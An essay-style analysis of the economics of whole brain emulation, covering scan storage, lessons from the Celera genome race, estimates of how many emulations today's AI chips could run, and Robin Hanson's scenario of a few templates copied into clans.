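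To study molecules that the microscope didn't record, a laboratory would have to go back to the tissue. Technicians can re-image slices kept on tape, or stain expanded tissue with further labels. A whole human brain expanded 16-fold in each direction would fill about 5 cubic metres, so finding room for it would be easy, but keeping the gels and their molecules intact for years would be harder.

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected laboratories to convert the images into more compact forms, such as traced neurons, to avoid excessive storage. A laboratory that then deleted the images would save money but lose the chance to extract a better file later. Deletion makes sense if the alternative is to store a million petabytes, but hardware for compressed images might cost only 3% to 13% as much as a $4 billion scan. An owner who expected the models to improve would probably pay to keep the images.

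Several parties will probably have the first scan file, and only one will have the images. That party can stay ahead as long as better software produces noticeably better emulations from them. But its advantage is limited because a new file restarts the person from the moment of the scan. The new version would lack the memories and skills of copies that had already worked for ten years, and nobody knows how to transfer them.

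### Celera and the public genome project

The closest historical parallel is the race to read the human genome, the sequence of about 3 billion pairs of chemical letters in human DNA. Reading it took years of work on expensive machines, but the result fits in less than a gigabyte at two bits per letter pair. A scan file would be over two million times larger.

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and was due to finish by 2005. From 1996 its laboratories followed the Bermuda rules, which required them to put new sequences online within 24 hours. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and the equipment maker Perkin-Elmer launched a rival company, Celera Genomics, which aimed to sequence the genome in three years. Venter told a congressional subcommittee in 2000 that the goal had been to build an "information company" that would sell subscriptions.

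Celera's parent company also made the sequencing machines Celera used. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data-sharing rules, these new machines could run around the clock. Celera broke DNA at random into short pieces, read them and used software to put them back in order.

The public project responded by asking for more money and concentrating on a rough draft, according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*. It also brought its completion date forward to 2003. Talks between the two sides failed in March 2000. In the Sanger Centre's *Genome talks collapse over commercial ownership* (2000), the public side repeated its commitment to the 24-hour rule and claimed to have sequenced more than twice as many letters as Celera. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project continued and declared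 the genome complete in April 2003.

For those two years, Celera had data on some genes that the public project had not yet reached. It protected this data mainly by contract. Anyone could look at the sequence online or order a free DVD after promising not to redistribute the data or use it commercially. Larger institutions paid for access, with drug companies paying $5 million to $15 million a year and universities $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Companies also needed a licence to sell anything they developed from the data. Customers knew the data would soon be free, but according to Venter they didn't want to wait.

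Pollack (2005) reported in the New York Times article *Celera to Quit Selling Genome Information* that Celera's subscription service had about 25 companies and 200 academic institutions as subscribers at its peak. Celera's revenue reached $121 million in the year to June 2002, but the company expected only $29–32 million for the year to June 2005, mainly because subscriptions had expired. Celera had forced Venter out in 2002 and turned to developing drugs. In April 2005 it announced that it would close the service and give its human, mouse and rat data to GenBank, a free public database.

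Agres's *Dueling Databases* quotes Francis Collins, the head of the public project, as saying that it would be surprising if any other company based a business plan on selling subscriptions to genetic data. Incyte, which also sold such data, lost customers too as GenBank improved, and it also moved into drug development.

Celera also released its raw data. According to Technology Networks' *Applied Biosystems Assays and Microarray Products Are Now Referenced From Genomic Data*, this included the trace files, which record the signals from the sequencing machines, for 65 million stretches of DNA. Other scientists could use them to check Celera's work or redo it with better software. The owner of a brain scan could not release the raw images as easily, because few recipients could store them.

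Applied Biosystems, Celera's sister company, hoped that free data would lead more scientists to order its genetic tests. A company that rents out computers would have a similar motive for releasing scan files, since every additional copy needs hardware. It might even pay for scans and give the files away.

### How two years of exclusive rights affected research

Celera's rights were weak, but they still discouraged people from using the data. The economist Heidi Williams (2010) measured this in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* by following 27,882 genes until 2009. She compared the 1,682 that only Celera had sequenced in 2001 with 2,851 that the public project disclosed that year.

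| Outcome | Celera genes | Public genes | Estimated reduction after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15% |
| Genes with at least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% | 35% |
| Genes with a well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 21% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 23% |

The raw differences exaggerate the effect, because the public project had prioritised genes with known medical importance. The last column adjusts for this using the number of papers published on each gene before 2001, and gives the remaining gap as a share of the average for all genes. Williams puts the reduction at 20–30%, although the adjusted figure for papers is lower.

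She also ran two tests that avoid comparing Celera's genes with the public ones. In the first, she followed the same genes over time. Each had about 0.11 more papers a year after Celera's rights ended, a large increase relative to the average of 0.24. The second test used only Celera's genes, of which the public project re-sequenced 1,047 in 2002 and 635 in 2003. Earlier research on a gene did not predict the year it was re-sequenced, so the delay was close to random. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers per year. But years later, the genes re-sequenced in 2003 still had fewer known links to traits and diseases, and the gap was consistent with permanently losing one year of research.

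Williams suggests that negotiation was the main obstacle. Companies usually applied for a licence after they had spent money on research, when they were in a weak position to bargain. They also had to reveal their ideas to Celera, which developed products of its own. Academics could use the data for free, but one scientist wasn't sure whether the contract allowed her to share it with her graduate students.

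The study doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. Competition may have led the public project to finish sooner, and some researchers may have worked on other genes instead. Still, the results suggest that if one company had exclusive rights to a scan file for even a year or two, others would probably do less to improve the emulation or adapt it to new work, and they might never make up the lost research.

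### Where the comparison breaks down

Scientists have to study a genome before it becomes useful, while a scan file could do a person's work as soon as somebody ran it. This makes a scan file much easier to keep secret. Celera sold its genome data, so it had to show the data to customers. The owner of a scan file could run the copies in its own data centre and sell their work without showing anyone the file.

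Celera lost its monopoly because the public project resequenced the same genes. Human genomes are so similar that one person's DNA can largely stand in for another's, but the nearest substitute for a scan of one person's brain is a scan of a different person. A public project could scan volunteers and publish their files, but this would break a private monopoly only if the emulated volunteers could do the same jobs about as well. The scanning would also cost billions of dollars unless an existing plant did it.

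Unlike a genome, an emulated person might also refuse to cooperate. A thief who ran a stolen file would have to persuade the copy to work, though being able to restart it at will would give the thief a great deal of power over it.

### What could keep scans scarce

Encryption would protect a stored scan file as long as the key stayed secret, but the chips must work on decrypted data to run a copy. Some processors decrypt data only inside the chip, which would prevent the data centre's staff from reading it in memory. The owner would still depend on the chip's designers having made no mistakes.

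The file's size also gives some protection. If security software noticed any unexplained transfer faster than 1 gigabit per second, a thief would need at least six months to copy 2 petabytes over the network without raising an alarm. Celera's data would have taken a few seconds to copy at that speed.

The number of sites matters more. Suppose, for illustration, that each data centre with the file has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in any year. One data centre would have a 90% chance of keeping it secret for ten years, and twenty would have only a 13% chance. An owner could therefore keep a file secret for a long time by running it in one or two places, but then could not use much of the world's hardware. The most widely used templates would probably leak first.

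Celera's contracts for access to its genome data brought in substantial fees for a few years, but a contract would not bind someone who received a leaked scan file without signing anything. Other laws, such as those on trade secrets or copyright, might apply to that person, but only in countries willing to enforce them. Enforcement should be easier than it is for pirated films, because running an emulation takes a large computer installation that is hard to hide.

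Legal protection might also increase the number of templates by giving firms a reason to pay for scans. Williams notes that the hope of exclusive rights may have brought Celera into the race. A government could avoid this trade-off by buying the rights for a lump sum and releasing the file, as the economist Michael Kremer proposed for patents. The owner would recover the cost of the scan, and everyone else could use the template immediately.

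Celera's exclusivity lasted at most two years because the public project was already working to sequence the same genes. If a template had no free substitute, a right lasting decades could keep it scarce for that long.

Owners of existing files would lose little from a shortage of scanning if their copies could learn whatever work was needed. Scanning more people also brings smaller gains as the number already scanned grows. Suppose ability in some job follows a bell curve and a laboratory scans people at random. On average, the best of 10 people would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in scanning would add less than the one before. A laboratory that chose talented people from the start would gain even less from extra scans.

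But some buyers would want one particular person. The Oxford roadmap mentions backup copies and "digital immortality" as reasons individuals might value emulation, and a copy of somebody else would provide neither. If one person in a million wanted to be scanned, there would be about 8,000 customers, and plants that together scanned ten brains a year would take 800 years to serve them. Scanning could stay scarce long after employers had all the templates they needed, and the owners of the microscopes could charge these customers very high prices.

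A scan file does not age, but the scanned person's knowledge goes out of date. Someone scanned in 2045 would not know the tools and language of 2065. An operator could train one copy for several years, save it and make more copies from that version. If the training took five years and 10,000 copies then worked for ten years each, the training would add 0.005% to the hardware time. With only ten copies it would add 5%, which would still usually be cheaper than scanning someone new. Some childhood habits might be hard to change, but this would make old scans less valuable only in jobs where those habits mattered.

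All of this assumes that emulations can learn as people do, which may be the hardest part to reproduce. Most current brain models keep the connections between neurons fixed. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an emulation built that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form lasting memories. If the learning rules were slightly wrong, a copy might gradually change in ways that resemble the effects of long-term drug use. Operators would then have to restart copies often from the original file, erasing whatever they had learned. Getting a worker with up-to-date skills would require scanning a person who had learned them, so demand for scanning would continue until researchers got the learning rules right.

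## How many emulations the world's chips could run

Once someone has a scan file and software that can run it, the number of copies depends on how many chips each copy needs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 how much arithmetic a real-time model of a human brain would take. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* converted their figure into chips per copy and estimated that all the world's AI chips could run about 2,000 copies at the end of 2026. That estimate depends on an untested way of saving memory, and without it the number falls to about 900.

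### The arithmetic for one copy

The 2025 model divides each neuron into five compartments and calculates the electrical currents in each one. Its synapses become weaker or stronger for a moment after each use, but they learn nothing lasting. This puts it between levels 4 and 5 of the 2008 roadmap, which treat a neuron as one unit and as 10,000 compartments respectively. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and the arithmetic is:

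- 86 billion neurons × 3.45 million FLOP/s each = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- 170 trillion synapses × 80,000 FLOP/s each = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Synapses account for 98% of the total computation. An H100 is fastest at multiplying large blocks of numbers, which is most of what AI models do, but a brain model makes many small, scattered calculations that only the chip's general-purpose cores can handle. These cores perform 67 trillion operations per second, so one copy would need about 209,000 H100s.

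Moving the data would take even more chips. A simple program reads 16 bytes for every synapse at every step, which adds up to 27 exabytes (27 billion gigabytes) per second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes per second from its memory, so this program would need 9 million chips. If a better arrangement of the data cut the traffic tenfold, the program would still need 900,000.

djbinder estimates that giving an emulation long-term learning, so that it can form lasting memories, would roughly double the computing power and memory it needs, to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and about 5 petabytes.

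### Skipping the silent synapses

Neurons in the cortex fire about one to five times a second, so a synapse receives no spike in more than 99.9% of the steps. Event-driven software updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating all the changes since the previous spike at once. Each update takes about 100 operations, so at one spike per second a synapse needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000, or about 800 times fewer.

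The reduction for the whole brain is much smaller, because the neurons still need updating at every step, which takes 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and makes up most of the remaining work. Chips also handle scattered updates inefficiently, which roughly triples the effective computation needed for the synapses. The total is about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a fortieth of the original figure. Sending spikes between thousands of chips would cancel part of this reduction, so djbinder assumes that computation falls by a factor of 10 to 50 overall.

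Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 would double the chips' speed. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) found that a model of a small piece of cortex still gave accurate results with 16-bit synaptic strengths. The model's neurons were simpler than the ones in this estimate, and its synapses did not learn.

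With both savings, one copy would need roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, including long-term learning. The essay's appendix converts its central figure into about 5,000 chips, but the correct number is about 9,000, because the appendix counts the benefit of 16-bit numbers twice, first by halving the arithmetic and then by doubling the speed of the chip. The mistake doesn't affect the final estimate, because storing the synapses in memory takes more chips than the arithmetic does.

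### Memory decides the number of chips

A silent synapse takes up as much memory as an active one. The computer has to keep its strength, its recent history and the address of the neuron it connects to, ready for the next spike. With long-term learning and 16-bit numbers, this comes to about 3.5 petabytes:

chips per copy = synapse memory / memory per chip = 3.5 petabytes / 80 gigabytes ≈ 44,000

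The essay gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with 20,000 as the central figure. Keeping all the synapses would take 40,000. The lower figures are based on the assumption that engineers can delete the weakest synapses, which is called pruning. If they deleted about half, the rest would fit in 2 petabytes, the memory of 25,000 chips, which the essay rounds down to 20,000. The lowest figure requires deleting about 70%.

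Nobody has tested pruning on a detailed model of a brain, as the appendix acknowledges. Pruning could also matter more for an emulation of a particular person than for a generic one, because the pruned copy might still think like a human but not quite like the person who was scanned.

The estimate could also be too low. If the values that track learning need 32 bits, the synapses take up 4.5 petabytes and one copy needs about 56,000 chips.

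### The ceiling on copies

Forecasters add up different kinds of chip by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. The maximum number of emulations is the world's stock of H100-equivalents divided by the number each emulation needs.

The essay takes its figures for the world's stock of chips from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about rapid progress in AI. The scenario's forecast, based on the production capacity of the chip maker TSMC and trends in chip efficiency, is 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027.

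If the stock rose steadily between the first two figures, it would be about 33 million in early October 2026. Starting from the same 18 million and using the 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales that ITPro reported from Epoch AI gives about 36 million. Both calculations depend on the forecast's figure for 2025, so 35 million is only a rough estimate of the current stock.

| Date | H100-equivalents | Copies, half the synapses pruned | Copies, all synapses kept |
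|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 18 million | 900 | 410 |
| October 2026 | about 35 million | 1,750 | 800 |
| End of 2026 | 40 million | 2,000 | 910 |
| End of 2027 | 100 million | 5,000 | 2,300 |

These figures assume that all the world's AI chips run only emulations. djbinder considers 1% a generous share, which would allow 20 copies at the end of 2026, or nine with all the synapses. The chip stock is also measured in computing speed, while an emulation mainly needs memory. If new chips gained speed faster than memory, the number of copies would grow more slowly than the stock.

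With only 20 copies, scans would not stay scarce for long. A plant that scanned one brain a year could scan a different person for each copy in 20 years.

### How much the level of detail changes the answer

The same 40 million chips can perform about 2.7 × 10²¹ general-purpose operations per second and hold 3,200 petabytes. The table divides each total by what one copy needs at different levels of detail. The smaller of the two results is the most copies the chips could run.

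| Model | FLOP/s per copy | Memory per copy | Copies, by arithmetic | Copies, by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the brain's abilities by any method | 10¹⁵ | no estimate | 2.7 million | no estimate |
| Level 4, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8 petabytes | 2,700 | 400 |
| Five compartments, every synapse at every step | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.7 petabytes | 190 | 1,200 |
| Five compartments, event-driven, with learning | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 3.5 petabytes | 4,500 | 910 |
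| Level 5, electrophysiology | 10²² | 10 petabytes | 0.3 | 320 |
| Level 6, metabolome | 10²⁵ | 1,000 petabytes | 0.0003 | 3 |

At the roadmap's published figure for level 5, all the AI chips in the world could not run one person in real time. The roadmap's appendix has a much lower figure for the same neurons, 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If the lower figure is right, the chips would be fast enough to run about 2,200 copies but would have only enough memory for 320.

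The first row uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities, not to emulate it. A machine of that speed might do a person's job without having any of that person's memories or character, so the 2.7 million is a ceiling on workers of roughly human ability rather than on copies of people.

The memory an emulation needs varies less with its level of detail than the arithmetic does. From level 4 to level 5, the arithmetic rises ten-thousandfold and the memory by only a quarter. If event-driven software or better neuron models reduced the arithmetic enough, memory would become the limit, and the world's chips could run at most a few hundred to a thousand copies over a wide range of detail.

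### The largest simulations so far

No simulation has come close to emulating a person, but several have had as many neurons as a human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports that the Fudan simulation took 65 seconds for each second of brain time when the neurons fired seven times a second on average. At its slowest, it took almost 119 seconds.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many synapses as the earlier one. It ran on 18,432 computers of the LineShine machine in Shenzhen, and the main computation took about 50 minutes. The paper does not report how much brain time this covered, so the simulation's speed relative to a living brain is unknown.

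| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed compared with a living brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | 1/65 to 1/119 |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 computers | not reported |
| Piece of cortex (Schöfmann and colleagues) | 77,000 | 300 million | 4 chips | 22.7 times faster |

All three use very simple neurons and synapses that don't learn. Feng and colleagues left learning out because biologists don't yet know enough to set its rules for the whole brain.

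CerebroSim supports the view that arithmetic is not the main obstacle. It sustained 24 petaflops, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the computers it used. Most of the work in such a simulation is fetching scattered data from memory, with little arithmetic on each piece. The whole-brain version would not fit on fewer than 4,608 computers, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes the same kind of model as the Fudan simulation, also identifies memory size and the speed of memory and communication as the bottlenecks.

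One of CerebroSim's best methods for saving memory would not work for an emulation. Instead of storing synapses, the software can regenerate them from the same random seed whenever a neuron fires. In one test, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method works because a random process created the simulated wiring. A particular person's wiring can't be regenerated from a seed, so the computer would have to store every synapse. A generic human brain may therefore need much less memory than a copy of a particular person's brain.

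Simulating neurons in more detail takes far more hardware. The Allen Institute and its partners simulated a mouse cortex with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses on 145,728 computers of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. That is about 60 neurons per computer, compared with 4.7 million for CerebroSim. The machines differ, and the mouse team may have had memory to spare, but the comparison shows that a realistic human model is far beyond any simulation run so far.

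The essay's estimate also requires each chip to do about 80 times as much work as each of the Fudan team's processors did. With half the synapses pruned, 20,000 H100s would have to handle 1.8 times as many synapses as Fudan's 14,012 processors, and do it 65 times as fast. If the neurons fired once a second instead of seven times, each chip would have to do only about 12 times as much work. Newer chips should make up part of the difference, but the five-compartment neurons would add work.

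### Fast copies and slow copies

To run an emulation in real time, the chips must finish each step in 100 microseconds. If 20,000 chips share a brain, each one has about 4.3 million neurons, and calculating their currents takes about 11 microseconds. At five times real time a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves nine microseconds for everything else. At ten times real time a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the current calculations. djbinder concludes that emulations could run at up to about five times human speed.

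Five times real time may be too optimistic, because reaching the synapses in memory takes time. With half the synapses pruned and one spike a second, a real-time copy would move about 5.4 petabytes of synapse data per second. The 20,000 chips could move 60 petabytes per second at best, but by the essay's estimate, scattered access would reach only 10% to 30% of that. This leaves 6 to 18 petabytes per second, enough for one to three times real time. If the neurons fired three times a second, the copy might not keep up with a living brain.

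Spreading a simulation over more chips does not always make it faster. Schöfmann and colleagues ran their piece of cortex 22.7 times faster than real time on four Graphcore chips, but at most 15.6 times faster on eight. These chips are fast because each core has its own memory beside it, but that memory is small, so holding all of a human brain's synapses in the same way would take about 2.3 million chips.

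On the other hand, the essay probably exaggerates how much communication between chips would slow an emulation. It assumes that all the chips must synchronise at every step, but a spike takes time to travel in a real brain, so the software needs to deliver it only when it is due. The average delay in CerebroSim is 76 steps, and Feng and colleagues used that time to send spikes in the background. That makes distant parts of the brain easier to connect, though it doesn't shorten the 11 microseconds of neuron calculations. At a hundred times real time, a step would last one microsecond, about as long as one message takes to pass between two of LineShine's computers.

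*Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) describes Robin Hanson's argument that slowing an emulation down saves money only until memory becomes the main expense, because a slow copy needs as much memory as a fast one. Hanson's middle estimate, based on the prices and brain estimates of the time, was that the slowest copies would run at a ten-billionth of human speed.

The essay estimates that memory determines how many chips a copy needs to run in real time, so slowing the copy down while keeping it on the chips would save no money. An operator could save money by moving paused copies to cheaper storage and running them in turns. At the essay's cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing a 3.5-petabyte copy costs $70,000 a month. Running it on 44,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs $88,000 an hour. Running the copy therefore costs as much as storing it if it runs for about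 48 minutes a month, which averages roughly a thousandth of human speed.

If copies took turns at that speed, the chips could run more than 800,000 of them, rather than the 910 they could run at once, but the copies would do no more thinking in total. Storing them all would take about 3 zettabytes, three times as much as the uncompressed images from one human brain scan.

### Cost and power

At $2 per chip-hour, a copy on 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year if it runs continuously. The essay's full range is $20,000 to $80,000 an hour per copy. djbinder compares this with a senior employee who costs about $200 an hour. A copy running at one to five times real time would produce an hour of thought for $8,000 to $40,000, which is 40 to 200 times the employee's hourly cost.

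An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them would draw about 14 megawatts and 44,000 about 31. Servers, networks and cooling would add to this. A living brain uses about 20 watts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity alone for the 20,000 chips would cost about $1,100 an hour, more than five times the employee's cost.

Better hardware could reduce the power considerably. The Graphcore chips used 13 billionths of a joule for each spike delivered to a synapse. At that rate, a human brain firing once a second would draw about 2.2 megawatts. But the energy per spike counts only what the chips used, and it comes from a network of very simple neurons that fit on four chips.

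### Competing with AI for the same chips

Emulations would have to rent chips in a market where AI companies are the main customers. djbinder expects AI to reach general human ability well before anyone can emulate a person, and doubts that emulations could ever compete with it for ordinary work. One instance of a leading AI model needs about 8 to 16 H100s, so the 20,000 chips needed to run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 AI instances. Even if future models needed 100 chips each, the same chips could run 200 instances.

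The owner of the chips earns more from a copy only if

earnings of one copy > number of AI instances displaced × earnings of each instance

If each instance earned just enough to rent its 16 chips, or $32 an hour, a copy would have to earn $40,000 an hour to cover its own rent. If AI became more valuable, chip rents would rise and the copy would have to earn even more.

The essay also estimates that an AI model would write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulated person would take several hours at $40,000 an hour, which is about a million times as expensive. djbinder admits that these comparisons are not like for like. The memo comparison is the weakest because it assumes that both versions are equally good, while the chip comparison is harder to dismiss.

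djbinder adds that the brain is an inefficient design to copy. Evolution had to work with slow, chemical parts, and much of the brain does things that have little to do with abstract thought. An emulation has to reproduce all of it, while engineers can design an AI system for the task.

### Cheaper copies and particular people

A much cheaper copy could change this. Engineers might distil an emulation by training a smaller neural network to reproduce what the full model does. At $2 per chip-hour, a copy that ran on 100 H100s, a 200th of the essay's central figure, would cost as much as the $200-an-hour employee. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need only about 15 chips, so a reduction on this scale may be possible, but his estimate is not evidence that a copy of a particular person could be so small.

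How well distillation would work depends on the training data. If engineers could train the network on the spikes in each region of the brain, the full emulation would supply a great deal of data quickly. If they could use only its behaviour, the emulation might have to live through years of experience to produce enough data. djbinder guesses that engineers could distil the next few seconds of somebody's responses with fairly little computation, but is much less confident about distilling how the person's beliefs and memories would develop over months. A network trained only on behaviour would be a simulation rather than an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, with the same weakness as the language model trained on a diary.

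Distillation, like scanning, would be a one-time cost per template. Suppose it required running the full emulation for a year, at $350 million, and each distilled copy then cost $200 an hour to run. A single copy would have to work for about a year to recover the cost, while a thousand copies would recover it in about nine hours. The 40 million chips could then run 400,000 distilled copies instead of 2,000 full emulations, but an owner would have a strong reason to distil a few people and copy them many times.

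djbinder accepts that the case for emulations has to rest on something that specifically requires a human, such as a particular person's identity or values. Someone who wants to go on living as an emulation, for example, cannot buy that from an AI company. At $350 million a year, a person with $10 billion could afford about 28 years at real-time speed. At a thousandth of that speed, the chips and storage would cost about $1.7 million a year, but the customer would experience only about nine hours of life each year.

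Such customers could outbid AI companies for a small part of the market. Running a hundred emulations at full speed would take 2 million H100s, or 5% of the stock forecast for the end of 2026.

A government might also pay to run many copies of people it trusts, for example to oversee AI systems. djbinder thinks living people with AI tools could do this much more cheaply. In the most favourable case djbinder considers, countries agree to stop developing more powerful AI, leaving time for emulation to catch up. djbinder gives a roughly 1% chance that such an agreement happens and emulations turn out to be useful.

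## Hanson's economy of a few hundred people copied many times

By djbinder's estimate, an emulation on today's chips would cost about $40,000 an hour, far too much for ordinary work. Since the 1990s, Robin Hanson has studied what would happen if emulations were cheap. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he imagined that computers would match the brain's power, and researchers would learn to copy brains, before anyone could write equally intelligent software. He developed the idea into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which scans, models of brain cells and computers have all become cheap enough for emulations to replace people in most jobs.

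In the book's introduction, Hanson predicts billions and perhaps trillions of emulations, most of them copies of the thousand people best suited to the work. Reason magazine's review gives the number of people copied as a few hundred or perhaps a thousand. A trillion copies of a thousand people would average a billion copies per person.

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. Hanson describes his conclusions as "educated and often weak guesses", and he chose some of his numbers because they were simple to work with. According to blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Hanson expects the analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and in at least 10% regardless. One of those assumptions is that AI will be less than halfway to human ability when the first emulations arrive. If djbinder is right that AI will reach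 human ability before then, most of the demand for copied workers would disappear.

### Why one person could fill a whole occupation

Alexander illustrates the argument with a company that has a thousand vacancies for programmers. If it can hire only living people, the best programmer fills one vacancy and the company has to find 999 other people. With emulations, it can fill every vacancy with a copy of the best programmer.

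Even a small difference in ability would matter. Suppose copies of one accountant do 10% more work per hour of computing than copies of another. Hardware costs the same for both, so competition lowers the price of accounting until the better copies earn just enough to cover their hardware. At that price, the other accountant's copies earn about 91% of their hardware costs, so nobody will run them.

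Sandberg linked a small number of templates to a shortage of scanning, but competition to be copied would keep the number small even if scanning were free. Cheap scanning would let more people compete, but most would lose.

In 1994 Hanson explained how copying could spread without an employer planning it. He imagined an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether she has copies. An investor offers to lend a new copy the price of its hardware, and she agrees as long as she thinks the copy would find its life worth living after repaying the loan. Investors repeat the offer until lawyers' pay falls to the least she will accept. Most other lawyers then lose their jobs, and a large share of those who remain are copies of her. This takes only a few people like her, as long as there are enough that they can't all agree to keep pay high.

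The same could happen in trades that no emulated person knows, because copies of somebody else could borrow money to learn them. Hanson therefore thought that expensive scanning or a lack of volunteers would slow the replacement of human workers but not stop it.

Whether another scan is worth paying for depends on how many copies would use the result. If a new template is 1% more productive than the old one, it saves about 1% of the hardware cost of the job. The table shows how long that saving would take to repay a $1 billion scan. The first row uses djbinder's hardware cost, and the others use much lower costs.

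| Copies doing the job | Hardware per copy per year | Saving per year | Time to repay the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $350 million | $70 million | 14 years |
| 10,000 | $1 million | $100 million | 10 years |
| 1 million | $1 million | $10 billion | 5 weeks |

When there are few copies, it makes sense to retrain an existing template rather than scan a new person. In an economy as large as Hanson's, even a slightly better worker would justify a billion-dollar scan. But the new worker would take over the old template's jobs, so the number of people with many copies would stay about the same.

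### How long a head start would last

In the early years, employers could choose only from the few people that laboratories had scanned. Hanson argued in 1994 that these people would have a strong advantage over people scanned later if a scan cost much more than a copy, or if computers were so cheap that the first copies could run very fast. They would have more experience and lower costs, and employers would already know how well they worked. Billions of copies of the "first few dozen uploads" might then fill almost every kind of job.

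How much experience the copies gained would depend on their speed. In *The Age of Em* the typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a person, so copies of a template with a one-year lead could have centuries of practice. At djbinder's limit of five times human speed, the same lead would give them five years.

Hanson used this to argue against delaying emulation. Computers would keep improving during a delay, so the first templates could make more copies and run them faster when it ended, making the result more unequal. This follows if the delay also stops scanning. If a government banned running emulations but laboratories kept making ten scans a year, a 20-year ban would add 200 templates, all starting on the same day.

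In the book, the early templates lose their scarcity value once about a thousand scanned people compete for jobs and researchers have found about a thousand useful "tweaks" to emulated brains. By then almost all wages are within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

The time needed to scan a thousand brains depends on how fast the economy grows. Suppose one plant can scan one brain a year at the start, and the number of plants then grows in step with the economy. Hanson expects an emulation economy to double every month or so. At that rate, the plants would complete a thousand scans in about 13 months, plus some weeks for preparing tissue. At today's pace, with the economy doubling every 15 years, it would take about 83 years.

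Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks monthly doubling is absurd. On Econlib in 2016, he pointed to zoning, regulation and scarce natural resources, and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the growth rate. At double today's rate, a thousand scans would take about 49 years. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that someone could have made the same objection before farming or industry, and that growth had sped up enormously both times. If Caplan is right about growth, the shortage of scanners could protect the first templates for decades.

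Other parts of Hanson's scenario favour newcomers. He expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, who are useful immediately, and later scans to be of young people, who learn better. He also expects minds to become less flexible with experience, so a copy has to retire after a few centuries of its own time. At a thousand times human speed, a copy lives through three centuries in less than four months. An operator could restart from the original scan, but that would bring back a middle-aged person whose skills were out of date.

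Established templates would have a lasting advantage because everyone would already have worked with many of their copies and know what to expect from them. Hanson predicts that the most common groups of copies will know one another very well and discriminate against rarer ones, so a newcomer might have to be much better than an established worker to replace that worker.

### Clans

Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. He expects its members to trust one another more than families or identical twins do, so clans would take on many of the jobs that families, insurers and trade unions do now. They would raise money, bargain with employers, buy goods in bulk and advise members on careers and relationships, using the experience of millions of similar people.

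In Hanson's scenario the law also holds each clan responsible for what its members do, so the clan has a reason to police them and protect its reputation. The 1994 essay has an early version of this, in which lenders refuse to deal with anyone whose copies have deliberately defaulted.

With so few clans, a small number of groups would hold a great deal of political power. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities and to spend heavily on lobbying. He also expects favouritism within clans to be a worse problem than family favouritism is today. He thinks strong rulers would be more practical too, since a leader could run faster than everyone else and fill the most trusted posts with their own copies.

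Giving every copy one vote would work badly, partly because copies run at very different speeds. Hanson thinks weighting votes by speed might work, though it would require intrusive monitoring. One copy at a thousand times human speed would then have as many votes as a thousand copies at human speed. Votes would be roughly proportional to computing power, and a clan could gain influence by buying more of it.

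The number of templates also affects how easily clans could act together against everyone else. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson says his low-wage result assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and have not organised to avoid competing. Three dozen clans could reach such an agreement much more easily than a thousand, and could then decide how many copies anyone was allowed to run.

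Hanson and Caplan disagree about how much power living people would keep. Hanson expects them to own much of the emulation economy at first and to live comfortably on their investments, but with far less influence than they have now. Caplan replies that owners are in charge, and that emulations would dominate people no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders. In a comment on Caplan's review, Hanson asked how much control shareholders really have over public companies. The comparison supports Hanson's view if the managers are emulations too, because an annual shareholders' meeting would happen only once every thousand years of their time.

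### Shulman's argument for self-sacrifice

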